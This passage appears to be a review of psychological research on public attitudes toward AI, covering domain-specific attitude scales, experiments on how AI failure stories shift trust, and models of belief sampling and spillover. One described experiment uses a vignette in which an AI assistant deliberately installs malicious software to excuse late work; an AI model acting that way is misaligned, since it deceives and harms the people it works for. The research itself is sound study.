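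Some people preferred AI in hospitals and others preferred it in schools, but these differences largely cancelled out in the averages, which were almost identical at 2.36 for work, 2.48 for healthcare and 2.31 for education. Individuals' scores correlated at 0.51 between healthcare and education, 0.64 between work and healthcare, and 0.69 between work and education. Measurement error explains only part of the difference between domains. The healthcare and education scores had reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.78, so their corrected correlation is 0.51/√(0.83 × 0.78) = 0.63.

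A model with a single attitude behind all nine items fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.83. Adding smaller factors for particular domains and for feeling and behaviour raised the index to 0.98. The general factor in that model accounted for 67% of the variance that the items had in common, and the smaller factors accounted for the rest.

The 67% may be an overestimate, because all nine items are favourable. People who tend to agree with statements will score high in every domain, which makes their attitudes look more general than they are. Gnambs and colleagues left out unfavourable items to keep the scale short, arguing that they do not measure a separate attitude. The single score of the ATTARI-12 rests on the same disputed assumption. Without unfavourable items, the new scale does not measure perceived risk directly. The researchers have also not yet tested whether the domain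 scores predict people's use of AI at work, in healthcare or in education.

### When a general score is enough

General scores are best at predicting how people will judge many uses of AI taken together. The correlation of 0.68 between the positive GAAIS subscale and comfort with human-judgement tasks was based on an average of ten tasks, which is easier to predict than any single rating. If the tasks are similar in how closely they relate to the general attitude, then

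correlation with one task = correlation with the average × √((1 + (k − 1)·r)/k),

where k is the number of tasks and r their average correlation with one another. The comfort score had an alpha of 0.86, which implies that r is about 0.38. The positive subscale should then correlate at about 0.68 × √(4.42/10) = 0.45 with comfort with a single task. By the same calculation, the figure for the negative subscale is only 0.24.

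A correlation of 0.45 is useful for comparing people but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one judgement. In Schepman and Rodway's data, comfort with AI as a family doctor averaged 1.77, with a standard deviation of 1.11. Someone whose general attitude is one standard deviation above average would be expected to give a rating of 1.77 + 0.45 × 1.11 = 2.27, which is still on the uncomfortable side. Comfort with AI translation averaged 4.54, and someone one standard deviation below average would still be expected to rate it above 4. In these cases, the task matters more than the person's general attitude.

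Researchers can use a general score to study whether, for example, younger or older people tend to be more favourable towards AI, or to predict reactions across a wide range of ordinary uses. The score cannot show how much support a particular use has. To measure that, researchers need to ask about the use and state what the AI would do, because people may accept a system that recommends a treatment but reject one that chooses it. Specific questions are especially important for intrusive uses, such as surveillance, and for decisions about people's jobs, loans or liberty.

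Domain scales fall between general-attitude scales and judgements of particular uses. Gnambs and colleagues recommend their domain scale when attitudes are likely to differ between domains, and the ATTARI-12 when researchers want an attitude independent of any domain. They point out that the total score on their scale's nine items covers only work, healthcare and education, so it cannot replace a general scale.

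Asking both general and specific questions can help explain an objection. Suppose nurses oppose a hospital's plan to let AI set staffing levels. If their general attitude toward AI is also unfavourable, the hospital may face similar resistance to other AI systems. If it is favourable, the problem is more likely to be the plan itself, and a training course on the benefits of AI will probably not change their minds.

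## Do scores change after people read about or meet AI failures?

Nurses who hear that a hospital's staffing software left a ward short one night may think less of that software, stop relying on AI systems at work, or come to see AI as a whole as more dangerous or less useful. Researchers measure the first change with ratings of the specific system, the second with questions about trust, and the third with questions about AI in general. Each change can happen without the others, so a nurse can decide never to trust staffing software again and still think that AI does medicine a lot of good.

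Most of the evidence concerns trust or ratings of one system, so it may not apply to general attitudes. Some studies are experiments that randomly assign people to different material, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance comes from the material. Others show everyone the same material and compare their answers before and after, but those answers may change for other reasons, such as having answered the same questions before.

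### A fall after five incidents

Kox and Beretta (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Incidents*, had 139 people read five short accounts of incidents involving generative AI. Participants answered questions about their attitude towards AI and their trust in AI chatbots before and after reading. Both scores fell significantly. Everyone read the incidents, so there was no comparison group of people who hadn't.

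*The impact of AI literacy on the emotional reaction to AI mistakes* (Beretta, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, reports the same decline among 185 participants who read real-life scenarios in which AI made mistakes. Beretta measured trust with the Human-Computer Trust model, knowledge of AI with the Meta AI Literacy Scale, and attitude with questions based on a model by Hidalgo. The thesis and the conference paper come from the same university in the same year, and probably from the same project, so they are better counted as one piece of evidence. The attitude questions differ from those in the GAAIS and the other general scales, so the decline cannot be converted into GAAIS points.

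A statistically significant fall in scores can be small. If people's scores in the two rounds correlate at 0.75, the standard deviation of the changes is 0.71 times that of the scores. With 139 people, an average fall of only 0.12 standard deviations of the scores would then be significant, which is 0.07 of a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.6. The true fall may have been much larger, but significance alone is evidence of little more than that it was not zero.

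Participants who knew more about AI used chatbots more often, trusted them more and had more favourable attitudes. But AI literacy was unrelated to how far people's scores fell and to how they reacted to the incidents. It would be easy to conclude that knowledge offers no protection against bad news about AI. Changes in scores are hard to predict, however, because each contains the measurement error of two rounds. If both rounds are equally reliable and equally spread out, then

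reliability of the change = (reliability of the scores − correlation between rounds) / (1 − correlation between rounds).

With a scale reliability of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.75 between scores before and after, the reliability of the change scores is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. A true correlation of 0.25 between literacy and the change would then appear as about 0.25 × √0.40 = 0.16, just too weak to reach significance with 139 people. So the result rules out a strong effect of literacy but not a modest one.

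### Ratings of the system shown

Random assignment gives much firmer evidence that unfavourable information changes ratings of the system it describes. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an online experiment from December 2025 with 491 people, most of them recruited through a Chinese research platform. Each person read one of eight descriptions of a health chatbot.

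Each description had three parts. The first was a media text that stressed either the convenience of such chatbots or their inaccurate answers, missed warning signs and the harm from relying on them too much. The second identified the chatbot as either DocAI, a model for medical consultation, or ChatAI, a general-purpose model. The third was an earlier user's report that the chatbot had done better or worse than expected. The unfavourable report described problems such as vague or inconsistent explanations or missing warnings. Participants did not use the chatbot or see any of its answers.

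Participants then rated their attitude toward using this chatbot for health questions, their intention to use it, and its risk. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics as 2 × √(F/N), where F is the statistic for a comparison between two halves of the sample and N is 491.

| Comparison | Attitude toward using it | Intention to use it | Perceived risk |
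|---|---|---|---|
| Media text on risks instead of benefits | About 0 | About 0 | +0.98 |
| Unfavourable user report instead of favourable | −0.64 | −0.46 | +0.54 |
| General-purpose model instead of medical | −0.47 | −0.34 | +0.44 |

Liu and Zhang compared an unfavourable report, the closest thing in this experiment to a negative case, with a favourable report rather than a neutral one. All three ratings differed by roughly half a standard deviation between the two groups, but the gap of 0.64 in attitude could mean that bad news lowered ratings, that good news raised them, or both. Measuring the effect of failure alone would require a third group that hears nothing about how the chatbot performed.

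The media text raised perceived risk by almost a full standard deviation but did not change, on average, people's attitude toward using the chatbot. A questionnaire that combined risk and usefulness in one score would have made this contrast harder to see. Some of the rise may just reflect people repeating what they had read, because the text warned of wrong answers and harm, and the risk items asked about harm, wrong decisions and uncertainty. In a pretest with 160 other people, those who read the text on risks rated its emphasis on risk 0.83 standard deviations higher than those who read the text on benefits rated theirs. The effect on perceived risk was therefore at least as large as the effect on how much people noticed the text's emphasis.

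Attitudes did not change on average, but oddly, the most favourable ones, at 5.36 out of 7, came from people who had read about the risks of health chatbots and then learned that the medical model had done better than expected. Perhaps good news improves attitudes more when it follows a warning. The interaction was small and barely significant, though, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

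Liu and Zhang measured general attitude toward AI only before people read the descriptions, so that they could adjust for it in a check on their main results. Their experiment therefore shows that a report about one health chatbot changes views of that chatbot, but not whether it also changes general attitude toward AI.

Material about harm does not always change how people rate a particular use of AI. In a supplementary survey for *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked each person about one of ten imaginary AI systems, such as a lawyer, a telemarketer or a nutrition adviser. People said whether anyone should develop the system and whether they would use it. They then listed the harms and benefits of developing it and of not developing it, and answered both questions again. The researchers found that making these lists had "almost no effect" on the answers.

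The main exception was a personalised lifestyle coach. After people listed harms and benefits, the share in favour of developing it fell by 20 percentage points (a fall of 0.40 in the average score, with each person in favour counted as +1 and each person against as −1). But the researchers had six measures for each of the ten systems: the two judgements, people's confidence in each, and each judgement multiplied by confidence. If they tested all 60 combinations, about three results would be significant by chance alone, and they report four. This was again a before-and-after comparison, and since people had to think of benefits too, it provides little evidence about the effect of a one-sided list of harms.

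### Trust can rise after people look for problems

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. They held 551 conversations with the chatbot and flagged any problems they found. On average, participants considered it more trustworthy afterwards than before, whether or not they had found a problem.

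This is the opposite of what Kox and Beretta found, but the two groups had different experiences. People who read about an incident learn only what went wrong, because the researcher chose the case for that reason, while people who test a chatbot also see its good answers. Most of the chatbot testers asked about topics from their everyday lives and often failed to find the problems they had expected, so the chatbot may have exceeded their expectations. Tolsdorf and colleagues also suggest that people judged it by how useful it seemed and treated its answers as deliberate and reasoned.

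The rise in trust is a before-and-after result, and the comparison between people who found problems and people who didn't wasn't randomized either. Those who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to flag fewer problems, so the two groups already differed. These results therefore don't show that discovering a failure leaves trust unharmed. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a chatbot that fails.

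Random assignment does not help much if the groups end up rating different things. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) surveyed 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel in March and April 2024. Half, chosen at random, read three short texts about advances in AI, and the rest read about non-AI advances in the same three scientific fields. After each text, participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they trusted the advance it described, so the two groups rated different advances.

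| Field | AI text | Other text | Difference in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistics | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do with language | How babies learn language from rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Dating | Chatbot companions such as Replika | Oxytocin and dopamine in romantic love | −1.22 |

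People trusted the AI advances less than the other advances in all three fields, and by a wide margin in two. Nikolova and Angrisani describe this as a decrease in trust caused by information about AI, but their experiment only compares trust in these particular advances. Nobody rated their trust in AI before reading, so the experiment can't show that the texts lowered it, and people may already have distrusted products such as Replika just as much.

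The texts also differ in ways other than the presence of AI. Replika is a product that a person could come to depend on, while the role of oxytocin in love is a research finding that readers don't have to act on. This may help explain why the gap was largest for dating. The two medical texts are more alike, since both describe ways of dealing with cancer, and the gap was smallest for them.

For each advance, participants also rated their fear, excitement and understanding, and its potential to benefit humanity. In medicine, differences in these four ratings accounted for about 90% of the small gap in trust. In dating they accounted for 64%, with lower expected benefit contributing the most. So the "trust" rating was partly a judgement of usefulness. The texts weren't about failures and the questions weren't about AI as a whole, so the experiment is mainly useful as a warning that trust in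 AI varies a great deal with the example.

A very small study suggests that trust and general attitude can move in opposite directions. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) reports on workshops that used ChatGPT. Before and after the workshops, twelve participants answered the Short GAAIS-10 and a single question about how much they trusted information or advice from AI chatbots. Average trust fell from 3.33 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, while the average general attitude rose from 3.23 to 3.59.

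With 12 people, a fall of 0.42 in average trust is equivalent to five participants each scoring one point lower. One person also accounts for about a quarter of the average rise in general attitude, because the lowest score was 1.9 before the workshop and 3.0 after it, so that person must have risen by at least 1.1 points. There was no comparison group, and these figures can't establish how such workshops affect people's attitudes. But trust fell while general attitude rose, so a researcher shouldn't report a fall in trust as a fall in general attitude. Someone who has spent an afternoon with a chatbot may learn to check its advice and also see more uses for AI.

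### Ratings of AI in general

The clearest experimental evidence of a limit to such effects comes from people's first conversations with a chatbot. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of chatbots. Some had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the others did not.

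Those who talked to the chatbot feared it less, enjoyed it more, and had a more critical and realistic idea of its abilities. They were somewhat less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that contact with one system can change people's feelings about that system without changing their feelings about AI more broadly.

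This counts against the idea that any striking experience with one AI changes a person's whole outlook, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If each group had about 110 people, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about four times in ten. Kox and Beretta's before-and-after comparison could have detected a fall of just over 0.1 standard deviations, so an effect between those sizes could have produced both results. The experiences also differed in more than whether they were good or bad, since one was a pleasant chat and the other was a report about harm. People may well draw wider conclusions from a failure than from a success, but Schmidt and colleagues' experiment did not test this.

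Other experiments show that a description of one AI can change ratings of AI in general, even when that AI has not failed. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 participants in total. They described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. They kept reactions to that AI separate from reactions to AI in general, which few other researchers do.

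Describing an AI as autonomous in a short text made people see AI in general as more threatening, but it did not change their views about regulation. Describing the AI as sentient had inconsistent effects on both. Pauketat and colleagues also cite earlier research in which describing a robot as autonomous made people more negative about robots as a whole and more supportive of halting robotics research.

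This result complicates studies of AI failures, because a typical story about an AI that did harm also describes an AI that acted on its own. If perceived risk rises after such a story, the harm, the autonomy, or both may be responsible. A researcher could separate them by also testing a story in which the same AI acts on its own and nothing goes wrong.

The largest shift in a rating of AI as a whole appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at an evening event at Harvard University heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Their median estimate of the probability of such a disaster, if the development of advanced AI went on unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Of those who answered afterwards, 96% agreed that the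 risk should be a global priority.

An increase of 20 percentage points is large, but it concerns one extreme outcome, not perceived risk in general. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and many already put the chance of disaster at 50%. The researchers argue that people really did change their beliefs, partly because those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident in them. But that correlation was only 0.29, and people who wanted to show that the speakers had persuaded them might well have raised both their estimates and their confidence ratings.

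Favourable material can have the opposite effect. *Artificial Intelligence in the Future of Psychology* (Reinytė, Kučinskas and colleagues, 2025), a Lithuanian study, found that psychology students had more positive attitudes toward AI after a scientific presentation about it. Students who saw more advantages in AI afterwards tended to have felt more surprise and fear, and less contempt and disgust. If fear can accompany a more favourable view, a frightening case may not always lower a general score.

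In these two studies, attitudes moved in the direction of the material, as they did after the incidents in Kox and Beretta's study. This could be because the material persuaded people or because they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence for the effect than it would be if each had a comparison group.

The main survey for *Why (not) use AI?* could have provided a better test. Mun and colleagues asked 197 people how the growing presence of AI in daily life and society made them feel, on a five-point scale. Each participant then judged five AI systems and answered the same question again. A random half judged systems that would replace workers, such as lawyers or elementary school teachers, and the rest judged systems for personal health. The average judgements imply that people favoured developing the health systems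 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the systems that would replace workers.

The main findings concern these separate judgements, not the change in people's feelings about AI as a whole. But the design would allow a fair comparison of that change. Both groups answered the general question twice and judged five systems, so repetition alone should affect them equally. If feelings about AI fell further among those who had judged the robot lawyer and the robot teacher, the type of system would be the likely cause. This would not show how reading about failures affects feelings, because the participants had not read about any. They had also explained what would change their minds about each system, which probably kept them thinking about arguments on both sides.

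### What people already know

A case should change people's attitudes more when they learn something new from it. At the Harvard event, people who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the size of the shift. Kox and Beretta found no such pattern with AI literacy. The difference may be due to chance or to the measures, since someone can be good at using chatbots without having heard of a particular kind of failure.

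Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, provide some evidence of which AI failures would be new to people. They wrote 24 scenarios, each combining an everyday use of a chatbot with something that went wrong, and randomly assigned 960 people in the US to them. In one, the user is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks for recipes without nuts. The researchers invented a chatbot called Waso so that opinions of ChatGPT or another real product would not affect the answers.

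Participants were widely aware of failures that users can see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of less visible problems, such as how developers collect and use data. A story about a chatbot making up a reference may therefore barely change a general attitude score, because most people have already taken such errors into account, while a story about where the training data came from could change it more. This is a prediction based on what people know, and the researchers did not measure it.

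Because each scenario separates the use from the failure, researchers could also compare the risks people name for the use alone with those they name once they know what went wrong. This would show how much of a person's concern comes from learning about the failure, but it would not measure perceived risk directly. Someone who has just read about a chatbot's recipe with nuts in it may add allergies to their list of risks and still think the chatbot is quite safe.

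### How long a change lasts

These studies measured changes in people's answers around a single session or event, so they don't show whether the changes last for a week. Nikolova and Angrisani, whose participants took about four minutes to complete the whole survey, call for studies that follow trust over a longer period.

Whether a brief effect matters depends on how the score is used. A researcher who asks people about AI in general a few minutes after showing them five incidents has to worry about the immediate effect, even if it would be gone by the next morning. An effect that brief is of little interest to someone who wants to know whether news of AI failures turns the public against AI. The effect could also grow if people who have read about one incident start to notice others.

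A follow-up after several months would also be hard to interpret, because opinions change for reasons unrelated to the study. For example, Baumann and colleagues found that acceptance of AI decisions fell in Switzerland between early 2022 and the summer of 2023. If researchers had shown the 2022 respondents AI failures and surveyed them again in 2023, they could have mistaken this national decline for a lasting effect of the failures.

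## Why can one AI's failure change ratings of AI in general?

People can rate AI on a questionnaire without having formed an opinion of it beforehand. *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments* (Koriat and Adiv, 2011) describes a dispute over whether attitudes are lasting predispositions or judgments that people construct on the spot from whatever information is accessible. Zaller and Feldman (1992) lean towards the second view. They argue that most citizens have no ready-made attitudes as specific as the questions in political surveys, only a mix of partly inconsistent ideas. If the same is true of AI, a story about a failure can change a person's rating simply because they have it in mind when they answer.

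### An average of what comes to mind

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering an attitude question into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgement, and picks one of the available answers. Survey respondents are usually in a hurry and not very interested, so they retrieve only a sample of what they believe. This sample over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily, including anything they have just been thinking about. Psychologists call this account belief sampling.

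In one experiment, people who had answered four questions about women's rights were more supportive of legal abortion than people who had answered four about traditional values. A third group, which had answered neutral questions, came in between. The questions on women's rights contained no new argument for abortion, so they probably worked by reminding people of beliefs they already held. A story about an AI failure can also remind people of beliefs they already hold, and it gives them something new to remember.

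Suppose a nurse rates AI in general from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) by averaging four considerations. Translation software scores 5, programs that read medical scans score 4, job losses score 2 and spying scores 2. The rating is 13/4 = 3.25. The nurse then reads about staffing software that left a ward short at night, which scores 1. The new rating is 14/5 = 2.8, with the other four scores unchanged. In general,

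change in rating = (s − m)/(n + 1),

where m is the average of the n considerations that would have come to mind anyway and s is the score of the case. Five such stories, as many as Kox and Beretta showed their participants, would lower the nurse's rating to 18/9 = 2.0.

The formula assumes that the case is added to the other considerations without replacing any. But people usually stop searching their memory once they have enough for an answer (Schwarz and Bless, 2007, *Mental Construal Processes*). If the nurse stops at four considerations and the staffing software replaces translation, the rating drops to 9/4 = 2.25. The story may also bring related worries to mind, such as other ways employers use software to manage people.

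A case can also affect how people interpret the question, which is an earlier step. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal before the US Congress. After a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions. People apparently guessed that the bill was meant to fight inflation. With another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the wording made clear what the issue was. Similarly, someone who has just read about staffing software may take "AI" to mean software that manages employees. A printed definition of AI should reduce this misunderstanding, but respondents who understand the question may still think of the staffing software first.

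News coverage can change how much weight people give a topic when they make a general judgment. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe a study in which people watched about 40 minutes of television news and then rated President Carter's handling of energy policy and his performance overall. The two ratings were more closely correlated among people who had seen more stories about energy. Researchers could look for the same pattern with AI. If people base their general rating of AI partly on one system's failure, that rating should correlate more strongly with their rating of the failed system when they see the story before giving their ratings.

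### When the case counts as an exception

Schwarz and Bless's inclusion/exclusion model explains how a bad case can improve a rating, which couldn't happen if people only averaged. In the model, people judge something by comparing their mental picture of it with their picture of some standard. If they include a case in their picture of the thing, the rating moves towards the case (assimilation). If they leave it out, it may become part of the standard and push the rating the other way (contrast).

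Bless and Schwarz (1991) tested this on political scandals in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*. They had 32 students in Mannheim rate the trustworthiness of West German politicians from 1 to 11, after asking half of them to name politicians involved in a recent scandal. Among students who began by rating politicians in general, those who had recalled the scandal gave an average of 3.4, compared with 5.0 for the others. Among students who began by rating three individual politicians who had no part in the scandal, those who had recalled it gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 compared with 4.9. Students could include the disgraced politicians in their picture of politicians in general but not in their picture of a different person, who looked more trustworthy by comparison.

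Each of these averages comes from only eight students, and the higher trust in individuals narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. However, *Reducing context effects by adding context information* (Bless, Igou and colleagues, 2000) found the same two opposite effects, and both became weaker when people also thought of other relevant politicians.

The nurse's rating can illustrate both effects if it also depends on a comparison:

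rating = 3 + T − S,

where T is the average score of what the nurse counts as AI and S is the average score of what the nurse compares AI with. Before the story, T is 3.25. Suppose that the standard consists of four other technologies with an average of 3, so the rating is 3.25 as before.

| What the nurse does with the staffing software | T | S | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not read about it | 3.25 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
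| Counts it as AI | 14/5 = 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Sets it apart and compares AI with it | 3.25 | 13/5 = 2.6 | 3.65 |
| Sets it apart and ignores it | 3.25 | 3.0 | 3.25 |

The same failure lowers the rating by 0.45 or raises it by 0.40. If the nurse counts the software as AI but also reads about a successful system that scores 4, the rating falls only to 18/6 = 3.0. This matches the weaker effect that Bless and colleagues found.

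Whether people include a case when they rate a category depends partly on how a researcher describes it. Schwarz and Bless report an experiment in which everyone saw the same list of moderately typical television shows. Some people picked two they considered typically bad, and others picked two they considered atypically bad. Ratings of television shows in general moved towards the shows people had called typical and away from those they had called atypical. A story that describes an AI failure as "the latest in a series" could therefore have the opposite effect on ratings of AI in general from one that describes it as a freak accident.

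People may also leave a case out of their rating of AI when they realise they are thinking of it only because someone showed it to them. They are more likely to do this with a text from an experimenter than with a thought that seems to be their own. Noticing and correcting for such an influence takes effort, so participants who rush through an online study will more often include the case.

People also leave something out of a general judgment to avoid repeating themselves. In a survey that Schwarz and Bless describe, satisfaction with marriage and with life as a whole correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the marriage question did. But when a joint introduction presented marriage and life in general as two subjects, the correlation fell to 0.18, even though marriage still came first. Respondents seem to have taken the general question to mean the rest of their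 lives. Someone who has just rated the staffing software and is then asked about AI in general under the same heading may likewise rate only the other AI.

### From one algorithm to another

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the most extensive evidence on how people generalise from AI failures. In its 13 studies, with 3,724 participants in total, people generalised an algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than a person's failure to another person. Longoni and colleagues call this difference algorithmic transference. Most of the studies concerned government services, such as disability benefits and fraud checks.

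In one study, 502 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read that 35% to 40% of US unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. They then read that Michigan had employed either an algorithm or a person to calculate these benefits, and that most of the results were wrong. They estimated how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) employed by Arkansas would also make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations.

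Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived similarity among AI systems. People see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, and algorithms are another group. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such tasks at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point difference in expected failure. The remaining 0.19 was not distinguishable from zero.

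The mediation analysis is fairly weak evidence that perceived similarity is the cause, because participants rated similarity after they had predicted the second failure. Someone who has just said that the Arkansas algorithm will probably go wrong may call algorithms alike to justify that prediction. A further experiment with 403 people addressed this problem by varying how similar the algorithms were said to be. Some participants read that different contractors train the states' algorithms and that the algorithms therefore have very little in common.

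| Expected failure of the second algorithm or person (1 to 7) | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| No information about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Told that members of the group differ widely | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The information removed the effect, since the remaining gap of 0.19 was not significant. This counts against simple distrust of algorithms as the explanation, because distrust should have persisted after participants learned that different contractors were involved. However, the text came close to telling participants not to generalise, and some may have just followed that hint.

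The gap also disappeared in a study of 304 people when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Expected failure was then 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone. But participants may have expected the person to catch mistakes, rather than thinking that the first failure had nothing to do with the second algorithm.

These studies all compare an algorithm's failure with a person's failure. No group read about a system that worked properly, so they cannot show how much the story itself raised expectations of failure, or whether people generalise more from failures than from successes.

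The results seem to conflict with the scandal experiment, in which bad politicians made other individuals look better. Michigan's failed algorithm might likewise have made Arkansas's look better, but it did not. Bless and Schwarz suggest that people asked about an unknown politician would have to rely on their picture of politicians in general, whereas the students in their experiment knew the politicians they rated. Few participants rating the Arkansas benefits algorithm can have known anything about it. On this reasoning, one obscure system's failure will lower ratings of other obscure systems but may improve ratings of a familiar one.

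Schwarz and Bless expect contrast to be more likely when a category seems homogeneous, because fewer things fit into it, but Longoni and colleagues find more generalisation for the group that seems more homogeneous. Both could be right if seeing AIs as similar makes people stricter about what counts as a normal AI, but also leads them to infer more about other AIs from each case that does count. Longoni and colleagues tested miscalculated benefits, an ordinary failure that fits easily into most people's idea of an algorithm. They did not test failures so strange that people might refuse to include them in the category.

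### From one assistant to all AIs

Predicting that another benefits algorithm will make mistakes is a much narrower judgment than rating AI as a whole. Research on moral spillover comes closer to explaining the broader judgment. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) defines moral spillover as the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviour from one setting to another, for instance from one robot to robots in general. The review mentions a study in which contact with a robot worsened attitudes toward all robots among people who already disliked them.

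*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments that tested spillover, with 720 and 684 US participants. Participants read about a human or AI assistant who does calculations and searches for information in an office with an important deadline. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to create an excuse for falling behind. Colleagues cannot do their work properly, and many are scolded. In the neutral version, the assistant follows standard procedure to download software for the job, and the day goes on as usual.

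Participants then rated the assistant and its group on negative moral agency, the researchers' term for how likely each was to act immorally. Six items, each rated from 1 to 7, covered behaviour such as doing something illegal against an authority's orders. In the first experiment, the group was chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and the groups were "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general".

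| Who acted | Rating of the assistant (neutral, immoral) | Group | Rating of the group (neutral, immoral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2.63, 4.53 | Chatbot assistants | 2.74, 3.93 |
| Human | 2.67, 5.30 | Human personal assistants | 2.67, 3.49 |
| AI named Ezal | 2.38, 5.17 | AIs in general | 2.51, 3.61 |
| Human named Ezal | 2.70, 5.58 | Humans in general | 4.05, 4.15 |

One act of sabotage by an AI made people think worse of AIs in general, but sabotage by a human barely affected their view of humanity. The standard errors and group sizes imply that ratings of negative moral agency rose by about 0.9 standard deviations for chatbot assistants, 0.7 for human assistants, 0.8 for AIs in general and 0.1 for humans in general. The published effect sizes are partial eta squared values, which give the share of variance a factor explains after setting aside the effects of the other factors. For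 ratings of the groups' negative moral agency, the assistant's behaviour had a value of 0.13 in the first experiment and 0.06 in the second, where the near-zero effect for humans lowers it.

Spillover was weaker on the other two measures, which were how likely the group was to act morally and how much moral concern it deserved. Partial eta squared was 0.06 and 0.02 in the first experiment, and 0.01 and 0.03 in the second. People who had read about the saboteur mainly expected more wrongdoing from AIs.

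Belief sampling offers a way to compare these results. Everyone read about one assistant, so if a group rating is an average,

difference in group rating = w × difference in rating of the assistant,

where w is the weight of that assistant in the average. For AIs in general, w is 1.10/2.79 = 0.39, as if the assistant were one of two or three examples that people had in mind. For humans in general it is 0.10/2.88 = 0.03, or one example among about 30. The weights in the first experiment were 0.63 for chatbot assistants and 0.31 for human ones.

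Manoli and colleagues tentatively explain the asymmetry by suggesting that AIs seem more alike than people do, and these weights fit that idea. The weights also fit another explanation, that people know thousands of humans and hardly any AIs. Participants already rated humanity 4.05 for immoral behaviour after reading about a blameless assistant, so reading about one saboteur gave them little new information. The researchers did not measure perceived similarity, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

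The first experiment found no significant difference between the spillover to chatbot assistants and to human assistants, in contrast to Longoni and colleagues' results. For the second, Manoli and colleagues gave the assistant a name, widened the groups and asked everyone to rate both humans and AIs. Widening the group from personal assistants to all of humanity is probably the most important change, but the design can't confirm this because they made the changes together.

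Neither research team measured perceived risk or usefulness. Expecting AI to behave more immorally should raise perceived risk to some extent, but these studies cannot show by how much.

The participants were also mostly Americans in online studies. Longoni and colleagues included samples that matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, but these do not represent other countries. Manoli and colleagues excluded 16% of the people they recruited for the first experiment and 21% for the second, because they did not finish or failed checks such as a question about whether the assistant was a human or an AI. The people who remained were unusually attentive readers. Less attentive readers might generalise more, because treating a case as an exception takes effort, or less, because some would hardly notice the case.

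### Extreme cases, named systems and well-informed people

If people average the examples they think of, a more extreme case always has a larger effect. In the inclusion/exclusion model, this holds only while people still count the case as an example of AI. Schwarz and Bless describe experiments in which moderate examples shifted judgements towards them, while extreme ones shifted judgements away because they had too little in common with the thing people were judging. An AI system that wrongly refuses a loan might therefore lower ratings of AI more than a machine that tries to kill its owners.

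An AI that sabotages its own office to cover up late work is a rather outlandish example, yet ratings of AIs in general moved towards it. Perhaps people have such a vague idea of what a normal AI does that few examples seem too unusual to count. To test this, researchers would need to vary the severity of a failure in several steps and look for a point at which the effect shrinks or reverses.

In belief sampling, a system's name matters because of what it brings to mind. A story about ChatGPT may remind readers of times it helped them, which would weaken the effect of the bad news, while an invented product has no such associations. In the inclusion/exclusion model, a name can also make a system easier to set apart from other AIs. The name Ezal did not prevent spillover to all AIs, but it was unfamiliar, and the experiment had no unnamed version for comparison. It remains unclear whether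 a failure by a famous product would spill over more or less widely.

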